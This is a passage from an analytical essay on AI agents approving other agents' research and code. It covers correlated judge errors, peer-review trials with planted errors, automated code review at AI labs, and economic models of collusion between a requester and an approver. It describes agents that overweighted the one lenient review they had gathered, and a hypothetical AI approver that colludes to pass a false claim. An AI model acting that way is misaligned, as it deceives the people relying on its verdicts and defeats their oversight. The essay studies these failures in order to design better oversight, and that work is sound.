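[kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] / k² = σ²[1 + (k − 1)φ] / k.

The average of n fully independent reviewers would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

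n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

Kohli's panel of nine judges is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. A single requester and approver with the same correlation are equivalent to 2 / 1.391, or about 1.44. Larger panels help very little, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/φ, where φ is the correlation. Here that limit is about 2.6, and five judges already give just under 2.

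A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently at each level of difficulty, the vote should have reached about 94%. On two other inference datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other. A panel still protects against picking a poor judge, however, because someone without an answer key would not know which judge was best.

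Unanimous agreement was weaker evidence that a label was correct than it might seem. The nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. On another 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but chose different labels, so their disagreement was at least visible.

Using judges from different model families didn't solve the problem. The two pairs of judges that shared a company had correlations of about 0.44, but the highest correlation in the panel, 0.60, was between models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the effective number of independent votes to 1.94. Better methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, excluding one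 unstable method that helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

#### The comparison with people

Kohli also estimated how many independent votes human annotators were worth, by drawing ten labels per item from the 100 that people had given. Ten people were worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 independent votes on the three datasets, compared with 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 for the nine models. The difference in group size explains little of the gap, since a tenth model at the same correlation would raise the models' figure on the first dataset only to 2.21.

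The comparison favors people, though, because the answer key is their own majority opinion. If most annotators misread a sentence in the same way, their reading is treated as correct, so their shared error isn't counted and a model that reads the sentence properly is marked wrong. People probably do err more independently than these models, but how much more is uncertain.

#### What language inference can show about research review

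A research approver uses language inference when it decides whether a log supports the claim that a machine failed. Language inference benchmarks test only that step, with two short sentences, no tools and a fixed set of labels. People also disagree about many of Kohli's items. An approver that can open the raw data or rerun an experiment has more evidence, which may remove the correlation between its errors and the other agent's. If both agents trust the same flawed analysis script, the correlation may instead get stronger.

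The value of 0.391 should therefore not be used in calculations about research decisions. The formula still applies, as does the warning that seven families are not seven independent opinions. Kohli found a similar effective number, 1.99, when the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers, so the result is not limited to language inference. However, that task was also a choice between fixed options.

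### Shared errors that show up without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement as the share of false claims that two models both accept. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families. For each model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that infers a verdict from the model's internal activity instead of its text. Pairing probes across families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

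Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing a good pair matters far more than choosing a mixed one. But finding a good pair normally requires questions with known answers.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way around this, which they call the consistency floor. It uses pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and we can tell this without knowing which one is false. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error. The share of pairs where this happens is a lower bound on false agreement.

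Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those, both also accept the true statement. The consistency floor is then 6%, while the real rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other 4, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. Those answers are consistent, so without an answer key they look the same as correct ones.

For text verdicts, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor captured between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. For probes, it captured between 5% and 77%. A low floor does not mean that there are few shared errors, because a model trained to be consistent may rarely contradict itself and still be wrong. The method also fails if someone writes a pair in which both statements are true or both are false. Still, it takes little effort to use. One could ask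 two agents separately whether a log shows a hardware fault, and then whether it shows that there was none. If both agents answer yes to both questions, their agreement is not evidence of a fault.

### What the approver gets to see

An approver also picks up errors from the material it reads. Nurses who heard the expected dose before checking it were exposed to such errors, and so is an AI approver whenever the request includes the requester's reasoning.

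Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this with 500 factual questions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered them and got only 23% right. Other models then judged each answer, first without the reasoning behind it and then with it. Their published rates are shares of all answers. Dividing by the number of wrong and right answers gives the detection and false alarm rates:

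| Judge | Wrong answers rejected: answer only | Wrong answers rejected: with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | Right answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 26% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning misled the weaker judges, who accepted many more wrong answers after reading it. The stronger judges mostly used it to find errors, but they also rejected more right answers, perhaps because a correct answer can follow from a flawed argument. Claude caught 92% of the wrong answers but also rejected 44% of the right ones. The false alarm rates are based on only 116 right answers.

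When the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the answers, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more of them after reading its reasoning. An approver that can find the flaws in a weak requester's argument may miss them when the requester is equally capable. Tu and colleagues made the judges give a verdict without first working through the problem, so an approver that reasons for itself might be harder to persuade.

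#### Reviewing in a fresh session

A model that reviews its work in the same conversation where it did the work can still see everything it wrote earlier. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposed opening a new session and showing the model only the finished product, and reported that this improved error detection.

A larger follow-up weakens that claim. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Reviewers listed the faults they saw, and a program matched their lists with the planted errors:

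| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reported faults that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | 28% | 26% |
| Same model, same session, second round | 23% | 21% |
| Same model, fresh session | 27% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, product only | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4, product only | 40% | 28% |

The fresh session did not find more errors than the original one. A larger share of the faults it reported were planted errors, but the difference was not significant on a score that combines both measures. Only the repeated review in the same session was significantly worse than the fresh one. Repeating a review in the same session therefore seems to be a poor second check.

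The last column overstates false alarms because it counts real faults that nobody had planted. The comparison may also understate how well the fresh sessions did. The answer key was in Korean, but in one of the three rounds 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, and the matching program may have scored those too low. Song also could not check the same-model records against the original outputs. The case for a fresh session is still sensible, but this experiment provides little support for it.

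### Approvers that rarely refuse

Two models that approve nearly everything can pass the same bad request without sharing a misconception. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that AI models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a miss rate above 75%.

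Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a judge catches errors. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so an approver that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones is right only about 91% of the time, even though it catches some of the invalid items.

Stricter judges also reject more valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of invalid feedback, the best result of any judge, but also 16.2% of valid feedback. Per 1,000 items, of which 75 are invalid, it would reject 40 invalid items and 150 valid ones. Someone would have to check all 190 rejections to find the 40 correct ones, and might soon start overruling rejections without checking them.

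A majority vote of all 14 judges lowered detection to 19.2%, as expected when most judges miss most errors and the few who notice them are outvoted. Jain and colleagues instead rejected an item whenever at least four judges objected, which raised detection to 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of valid feedback. If each of the 14 judges independently rejected 25% of invalid items, 48% of those items would draw at least four objections. The real figure is lower partly because most judges fell short of 25%, and probably also because their objections clustered on the same obvious cases.

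These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may refuse more readily.

### What correlated reviewers still catch

An effective number of 1.44 sounds as if the approver adds less than half a reviewer. The number of errors caught is a better guide to what the approver is worth. The average judge in Kohli's panel was wrong on 32.5% of items. With a correlation of 0.391, the false approval formula gives the share on which two such judges are both wrong:

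0.325² + 0.391 × 0.325 × 0.675 ≈ 0.191, or 19.1%.

The second judge would thus be right on about 41% of the items that the first got wrong, compared with 67.5% if their errors were independent. It would also be wrong on about 20% of the items that the first got right, compared with 32.5% under independence. Correlation reduces false alarms as well as detection, because judges who share errors also tend to be right on the same items. The result was similar for Gorbett and colleagues' probes, where disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors. That is far below the rate calculated by assuming independence, but it would still be an improvement for an organization that now catches no errors.

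Song's experiment with planted errors showed a similar pattern. In one round, a fresh-session review found 56 of the 150 errors. A second review by the same model raised the total to 64, while a review by GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85. Independent reviewers with the same detection rates would have found about 96, so the two models shared blind spots, and neither found the other 65 errors. But GPT-5.4 still found 29 errors that the first review had missed.

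This gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from the difference between the models. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, as many as the two same-model reviews together. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair (52% against 57% on the 29 pieces where every session worked), and the gap was not significant.

As models improve, two of them can also make fewer shared errors even if their errors become more correlated. Suppose two older models each err on 20% of cases with a correlation of 0.3, and two newer ones each err on 5% with a correlation of 0.5. The older models are both wrong on 8.8% of cases, and the newer ones on only 2.6%. The trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues describe is therefore compatible with fewer false approvals overall. But the second signature adds less, because the newer approver misses 53% of its requester's errors,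 while the older one misses 44%.

Gorbett and colleagues found that probes had a false agreement rate of 9.1%, compared with 13.3% for the models' text verdicts, when both returned "true" at the same rate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text verdicts, so the improvement came from accuracy.

Correlated judges can also rank models well. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models scored one another's answers to questions from a test of common misconceptions. The average score a model received from the others correlated with its true accuracy at 0.90, compared with only 0.54 for the average score it gave itself. This supports using a different model as the approver. But dual sign-off depends on individual verdicts, and an average over 264 questions can be reliable even if many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

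On Chen's harder mixed test, the best of 15 models was wrong on 15% of questions, but all 15 were wrong on only 3%, so on 12% of questions the best model was wrong and at least one other was right. On a similar but easier set of questions, Chen tried four methods of predicting which model to trust, and none reliably beat always using the best one. An approver has an easier task than choosing the right model, because it only has to object, and a person or a new measurement can then settle which answer is right. But if all 14 other models could object, many of their objections would be to correct answers.

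## AI agents reviewing AI research decisions

Suppose an AI agent has trained a language model with a new method and asks to record that the method reduces deceptive answers. Once an approving agent agrees, other agents will build on the result without retesting it. In its request, the agent reports that the model answered deceptively on 120 of 400 test questions (30%) before the training and 92 (23%) after. The p-value is 0.025, meaning a gap at least this large would appear 2.5% of the time if the method had no effect.

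The approver could first look for data leakage, which occurs when test questions also appear in the training data. Suppose it searches the training files and finds near copies of 100 of the test questions. On those 100, deceptive answers fell from 30 to 14, perhaps because the model had memorized good answers. On the other 300, deceptive answers fell only from 90 to 78, and the p-value rises to 0.28.

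The baseline may also be wrong. The request compares the model before and after the new training, but almost any further training might change how a model answers. Suppose the approver trains another copy on ordinary text for the same time as a control, and it answers deceptively on 80 of the 300 questions. The new method then did better than the control by only two answers.

How strongly a significant result supports a method depends on how many versions the agent tried. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a useless method has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than the original model. If the logs contain eight tested versions and the agent reported only the best, the chance that at least one would look significantly better even if all eight were useless is 1 − 0.975⁸ = 18%, assuming independent comparisons.

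The hardest question is whether the metric measures deception. Suppose a grading model marks an answer as deceptive when it contradicts the tested model's answer to a neutral version of the same question. An answer such as "I can't be certain" never counts as deceptive, so a model could improve its score by becoming evasive. The approver can count the evasive answers but still has to judge whether they are better than deceptive ones.

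| What to check | What a search or new run can settle | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Whether test questions or near copies are in the training data | How similar two questions must be to count as copies |
| Baseline | Whether a control model does as well | Which other methods would be a fair comparison |
| Statistical test | Whether the p-value is right, how many versions the agent tried, and whether new training runs give the same result | Whether the remaining effect is large enough to matter |
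| Measure | How many answers became evasive, and how often a second grader agrees with the first | Whether a lower score means less deception |

Rerunning the requesting agent's own script would have reproduced the 120 and the 92 exactly and exposed none of these problems.

### Critics inside the loop and checks outside it

Many AI research systems already include a reviewer. A model writes a draft, the same model or another one criticizes it, and the cycle repeats. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of such systems, points out that self-criticism does not guarantee that anyone has independently checked a claim.

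FunSearch, which looks for new mathematical results by writing programs, tests each program with an automatic evaluator instead of relying on a model's opinion. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, had no such evaluator for many of its tasks. The ChemCrow paper reports that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it judged its own work.

In the deception example, searching for leaked questions and training a control model are external checks. Asking a second model whether the measure captures deception still leaves the decision to AI models, even if the second model comes from another company.

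In the survey, only one of the nine systems that ran a closed research loop by themselves had an externally validated test in that loop, and it was a materials-science system that predates language-model agents. Developers also release too little for outsiders to check the work. Of 24 systems that people can run, 83% come with their code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. An approver with only the code could repeat the analysis of the deception test but would not learn about the other seven versions. The release figures are more reliable than the count of closed-loop systems, because a second person who classified the systems agreed with the original classifications more on releases than on autonomy.

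### A reviewer that reruns the study

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which one agent does a study and another reruns and reviews it. The research agent used OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and the reviewer used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In each of five consecutive runs, the research agent chose its own question and wrote a paper. Four papers used satellite data, for example to detect changes in tree cover, and one used weather forecasts.

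The reviewer received a copy of each draft and its records. It ran the command that regenerates every reported number, checked that the plans were older than the results, and searched for earlier work. This took 20 to 73 minutes per paper.

All the numbers reproduced, but the reviewer still asked for major revisions to four papers and minor revisions to the fifth. Its main objections were about interpretation. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. Another paper treated a database as the truth and audited it using labels from the same database.

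Only one of the reviewer's 40 findings was critical. The paper tested whether satellite data help to match wetlands that have similar water conditions. As a control, the research agent had shuffled the data to remove any real information, and the shuffled data changed the results about as much as the real data did. The agent had written a rule in advance for this situation, but the abstract did not follow it and presented the improvement anyway. After the review, the agent restated its main result as "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established", where the embeddings are numerical summaries of the satellite images.

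This second check was useful because other agents might otherwise have built on a result that the study's own control contradicted. The research agent adopted 29 findings fully and 11 partly, but that is weak evidence that all 40 were right, because an agent may go along with its reviewer. The reviewer did not check the final versions. Two other AI models read them without the code or records and judged them at or near the level of a workshop paper, but no human expert had graded them, so it is unknown how many problems the reviewer missed. Fujimura also notes that the reviewer reran the research agent's own code, so a mistake in the code would have affected both runs in the same way.

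Access to the records probably mattered a lot. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarizes a test by Luo and colleagues, who audited research from two AI systems for hidden flaws in method. The set was balanced between sound and flawed work, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, and those that also used workflow records were right 81.5% of the time. According to Fujimura, the flaws included data leakage, misused metrics and choosing which results to report after seeing them, much the same problems as in the deception example.

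### Two papers that human experts rejected

In Fujimura's runs, the review changed what the papers claimed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two cases in which dozens of critical comments changed much less. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

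The agents collected reviews as they worked:

- Their own reviews came from a subagent that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it mostly returned a "weak reject".
- One outside AI tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. Other outside tools were much more critical.
- The human experts gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 6, both clear rejections.

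Both agents gave too much weight to the one lenient review and cited it as important context in their final reports. This is a risk whenever a requester can collect several opinions and choose which to quote. If each of four independent reviewers has a 20% chance of accepting a bad paper, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

The AI reviews raised many of the experts' objections. For example, an expert complained that the traits in the persona study looked hand-picked, and the agent's own final review had made the same complaint. But the AI reviews listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight, usually responding by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat. After an early rejection, though, the persona agent ran stronger experiments, and a test against a rival method overturned its headline claim. The reviews therefore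 seem to have helped keep a false claim out of the paper, although they did not lead to a good one.

Some review systems might even encourage agents to answer criticism with caveats. In *Discuss More, Comment Less*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a panel of six reviewer roles, all run on the same model. The panel is not allowed to raise a weakness that the paper under review already admits in its limitations section, so an agent could keep a fatal flaw out of the review by admitting it there. The panel also drops any comment that at least three of the other five reviewers oppose, which may silence the only reviewer who noticed an error. AI judges rated most papers higher after revision, but they were comparing the quality of the papers, and a better paper can still make a false claim.

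#### Why two rejections prove little

Kirgis and colleagues warn against concluding from the two cases that AI reviewers can recognize bad research, because both papers were bad. Suppose one reviewer rejects 90% of bad papers and 20% of good ones, while another rejects everything. The first would reject both papers with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the second with certainty. The two rejections are therefore slightly stronger evidence that a reviewer rejects everything than that it can tell bad papers from good ones.

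The fifteen rounds add little evidence because they covered successive drafts of the same two papers. A better test would also have had the reviewers judge some good papers. The human experts' verdicts also have a weakness, because the experts knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way.

Human reviewers don't reliably agree on which papers are good either. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures imply an acceptance rate of about 25%. Committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree on 37.5% of submissions (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), so the human committees did better than chance, but by less than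 one might hope.

### Trials with planted errors

Whether a paper deserves acceptance is partly a matter of taste, so several research groups have planted definite errors in papers and counted how many AI reviewers find. In November 2026, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They ranged from subtle ones, such as a changed second decimal, to blatant ones, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Twelve reviewing systems read the papers. The table gives the share of errors that five of them found in the astrophysics papers:

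| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |

All five worked from the same long instructions. With a one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 still found 61%, but Gemini found only 12%. The choice of model mattered most overall. Tools helped when they supplied something the model lacked. Claude found more errors in numbers and mathematics when it could run code, and Skepthical found the most wrong citations because it always retrieves and reads the cited papers.

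Skepthical's lead calls for some caution because Zubeldia and colleagues built the system and it combines models from three companies. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 81% of the errors and Skepthical found 77%, but the difference was not significant. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the tool whose leniency misled the two agents, found 41% of the errors in astrophysics.

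Missing information is harder to notice than wrong information. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best system, again GPT-5.5, caught 71. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One of these removed a statement that the paper reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. The seven unreported versions in the deception example are the same kind of omission, because every sentence in the request could still be true.

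Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, but adding different models revealed many. Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper and caught about seven planted errors, but nobody checked how many of the other comments were right.

Real errors may be harder to find than planted ones. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested models on 245 papers whose authors had withdrawn them because of a critical error. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, named that error in about half of the papers when it could list up to five problems. Two AI models judged only about 30% of the problems it listed to be real. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are probably a lower limit.

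In these trials, a reviewer mostly had to notice that something was false or inconsistent. Judging what a study is for can be harder. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. One AI reviewer spotted a physiologically impossible value, which appeared because the authors had listed numbers in the wrong order. Another seems to have criticized a method for not being more accurate than its rival, but the scientist assessing the review thought the aim may have been similar accuracy with less computation.

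### Seven months of results to check

AI reviewers might be worth using even if they were somewhat worse than people, because people cannot keep up. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a broad field or topic, mostly in optimization theory and the physical sciences. The agents had access to papers and computing tools and were told to keep making progress. Every result had to pass review by a new agent with no memory of the work.

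Within weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 papers and proposed eight programs of laboratory experiments. At three working days each, checking all 53 would take one person 159 working days, or more than seven months. Gusev and Bernal Neira think three days is probably too few.

Gusev and Bernal Neira had checked only part of this material and found no major scientific error. How reassuring this is depends on how much they checked. For example, if 10 of the 45 papers contained a major error, a perfect check of 10 papers picked at random would still have a 6% chance of finding none. Some results also have machine-checked proofs, but they had not yet confirmed that the formal statements match the drafts' claims.

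The agents had found every error that the two researchers knew of. In one case, agents had written a program to certify lower bounds for 289 optimization problems, and they reported success on 269. An agent later audited the work and found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 of the certificates passed a recheck, and further work raised the number to 203. None of the original bounds turned out to be false, but many had invalid justifications. So a later review by an agent can find errors that earlier work missed, and an automatic check can accept invalid work if the checking program is flawed.

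Nobody reviewed the same material independently of the agents, so errors that both the producing and the reviewing agents missed would not appear in any count. Gusev and Bernal Neira had models from two companies check each other's work, and recommend giving the reviewer no shared context and telling it to look for faults. They think using another developer's model reduces shared error but does not remove it, which fits the weak gains from mixed panels in the previous section. Because of subscription limits, OpenAI models did most of both the producing and the reviewing, so the pair's runs are not a strong test of cross-company review.

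### AI review inside the AI companies

AI companies already use AI to review much of the code that AI writes. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they take effect. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is an improvement, because all of these bugs had escaped the checks in place at the time, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

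The reviewer advises Anthropic's engineers, but a person still has to approve each change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, reported that the share of code changes receiving substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone.

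OpenAI also reviews every internal code change automatically. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) states that the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. On a set of known bugs, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than of those in AI-written code. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would subtler bugs in the AI-written code. The paper suggests that one kind of code may be harder to verify than the other.

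They also chose to accept more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a noisy reviewer. That is sensible for an adviser, but it makes a review with no objections weaker evidence that there are no bugs, and if the reviewer is an approver, raising no objections counts as approval. They warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

OpenAI's Auto-review feature uses an AI to decide whether its programming agent, Codex, may act outside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can affect. In OpenAI's illustration of internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex continued in a safer way after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Like the 93% for Claude Code, this approval rate is weak evidence of how good the approver is. OpenAI's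 report that Auto-review did well on its tests with dangerous actions is better evidence.

Anthropic was more cautious about research, and in June 2026 it still counted deciding "which results to trust" among the things people do better than AI. One of its own projects suggests why this is difficult. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem of having a weak model supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the measured performance gap. Claude agents closed 97%, but the method then did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The score was objective, but a high score did not show whether the method would work where Anthropic needed it.

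### Is agent review already good enough?

The best argument for relying on agent review is that the alternative may be unreliable human review or none. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite research in which human reviewers missed most planted errors. Many research decisions by agents would get no human review. An AI reviewer can rerun a study in an hour, and GPT-5.5 reviewed each of Litvak's papers for about 30 cents.

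An agent can also help a human reviewer choose which requests to check when there isn't time to check them all, even if it is no better than the reviewer at finding errors. The approver described earlier faced 60 requests a day, six of them wrong, and had time for 12 real checks. Each check catches 80% of errors, so checking 12 requests at random catches 16% of the day's errors. Suppose an agent first reads all 60 and flags 60% of the wrong requests and 10% of the good ones. The approver has time to check all of the roughly nine flagged requests, and together they catch 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% of the errors.

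A human reviewer may add little when a decision depends on questions with definite answers, such as whether test questions leaked into the training data, whether a table follows from the logs, or whether a control run used the same budget. If a mistake is also easy to undo, as with a short training run, waiting days for a human signature could do more harm than the occasional false approval.

The opposing argument is that agents are best at reviewing the things that matter least. All the numbers in Fujimura's five papers reproduced, and the serious problems were in the interpretation of those numbers. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did the engineering competently but showed poor judgement about what to test. A reviewer that finds 91% of wrong numbers is of limited help if the numbers are right and the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

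The trials may also overstate how well AI reviewers perform. AI models planted the errors in the trial by Zubeldia and colleagues, and Litvak worked with Claude, so the errors may resemble those that models readily produce. A requester trying to get approval is a harder test. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in some set-ups.

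In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental objection, that a critic built on a language model can only reorder ideas the base model already produces. If neither agent would propose evasive answers as an explanation for the lower deception score, a longer discussion won't help. Bisht and colleagues accept that mathematics is different, since a proof checker responds within seconds. Their argument is about natural science, where an experiment may take months and still need interpretation.

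In AI research, a new training run is slower than a proof check but usually faster than a laboratory experiment, and it can reveal something neither agent expected. The objection is also weaker for approval than for discovery, because an approver only has to notice that a claim lacks support. Fujimura's reviewer noticed this in the wetland study without having a better theory of wetlands.

Agents seem ready to decide the parts of a request that they can test, provided they have the logs and run the tests. The evidence does not yet support letting them decide alone whether a score means what the requester thinks it means. In the deception example, an agent could approve a record showing that the grader marked 78 of the trained model's answers on 300 clean questions as deceptive, compared with 80 for the control. It should not approve the claim that the method makes models less deceptive, and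 here the corrected numbers would be reason enough to refuse.

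## Collusion between requester and approver

An approving agent could see from the corrected numbers that the new method had not made the model less deceptive, and still approve the claim that it had. Doing so to help the requester would be collusion. A more skilled approver would not prevent this, because this one has already found the problem.

Collusion and shared error leave similar records: a bad request with two signatures. They differ in how the approver would treat the same request from a stranger. A colluding approver would reject it. At Citibank, the payment would have gone through whoever requested it, because all three people thought the wrong settings were right. Investigators can rarely run this test afterwards, so collusion is hard to prove. Société Générale suspected Kerviel's trading assistant of collusion, but the courts did not confirm it.

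### What it costs to keep an approver honest

Economists usually start from a model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), whose central theme is that coalitions inside an organization can make it much less efficient. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) explains the model plainly.

An owner employs a worker, who corresponds to the requester, and a supervisor, who corresponds to the approver. Conditions are sometimes good, so that a given output takes little effort, and sometimes bad. Only the worker always knows which. When conditions are good, he could claim they were bad and work less, so the owner has to pay him a bonus to work hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the true conditions. If she shows the owner proof that they are good, the owner can demand full effort without paying the bonus.

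The worker therefore has a bonus to lose, while a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by keeping quiet, so even a small bribe is enough to silence her. A more diligent supervisor doesn't change this, because she can take bribes to hide any extra proof she finds.

Tirole makes three assumptions that matter for dual sign-off: the supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it, the worker knows exactly what the supervisor has found, and both keep their side of the bargain even though no court would enforce it. The last assumption makes collusion easier than it may be in real life, where colluders may cheat each other.

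The owner can reward the supervisor for producing the proof, or shrink the worker's bonus so that he has less to protect and less to offer her. A smaller bonus also makes him work less hard. Rewards make the supervisor's income depend on what she happens to find, so if she dislikes risk, she will want extra pay for the uncertainty. The owner loses nothing to collusion if she doesn't mind risk at all, but has to give up the worker's bonus altogether if she cannot tolerate any.

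Even then, a cheap supervisor is worth hiring. She will still produce proof of bad conditions, because that helps the worker. A colluding approver can likewise give truthful evidence when a request looks suspicious but is sound.

#### A worked example

A bribe is often worth less to its recipient than to the person who pays it. The recipient may have to hide it, or accept it in an awkward form such as a holiday she didn't want. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) traces the version of the collusion model that includes these losses to Tirole's *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations* (1992).

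Let T be what concealment is worth to the requester, and λ the share of a side payment that survives the transfer. The requester will pay at most T, and the approver then receives at most λT. She has no reason to take the bribe if honest reporting brings her a reward R of at least that much:

R ≥ λT.

Suppose an employee submits an inflated invoice that would bring him $50,000, and a bribe is worth only 60% of its amount to the approver who takes it. The employee could offer up to the full $50,000 for the approver's silence, which would be worth 0.6 × $50,000 = $30,000 to the approver. The company would therefore have to offer a reward of at least $30,000 for reporting the invoice. Few companies pay close to that for a routine part of the job.

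Outside detection makes honesty cheaper. Let q be the chance that someone outside the deal later discovers the concealment, and F the penalty for the approver if that happens. Suppose the requester then loses the money but faces no further penalty, and neither of them minds risk. He now expects to gain only (1 − q)T, so he offers less, and she has to set the expected penalty against the bribe. The condition becomes

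R ≥ λ(1 − q)T − qF.

With a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of $40,000, the required reward is 0.6 × 0.8 × $50,000 − 0.2 × $40,000 = $16,000. With the same penalty and a detection chance of about 43%, the company needs no reward. If the company cannot make the approver pay anything, the 20% chance of detection lowers the required reward only to $24,000.

Someone whom the requester and approver cannot bring into the deal has to detect the collusion. Mookherjee writes that Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) extended Tirole's model in this direction by adding external auditors, who cross-check the reports of internal auditors who may be colluding with the workers.

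These numbers may not carry over to a $5 million invoice. In *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design*, the losses in a side deal depend on the stakes and on the colluders' attitudes to risk, so λ is not a constant. λ is probably high between close friends, who can repay each other in favors that neither has to hide.

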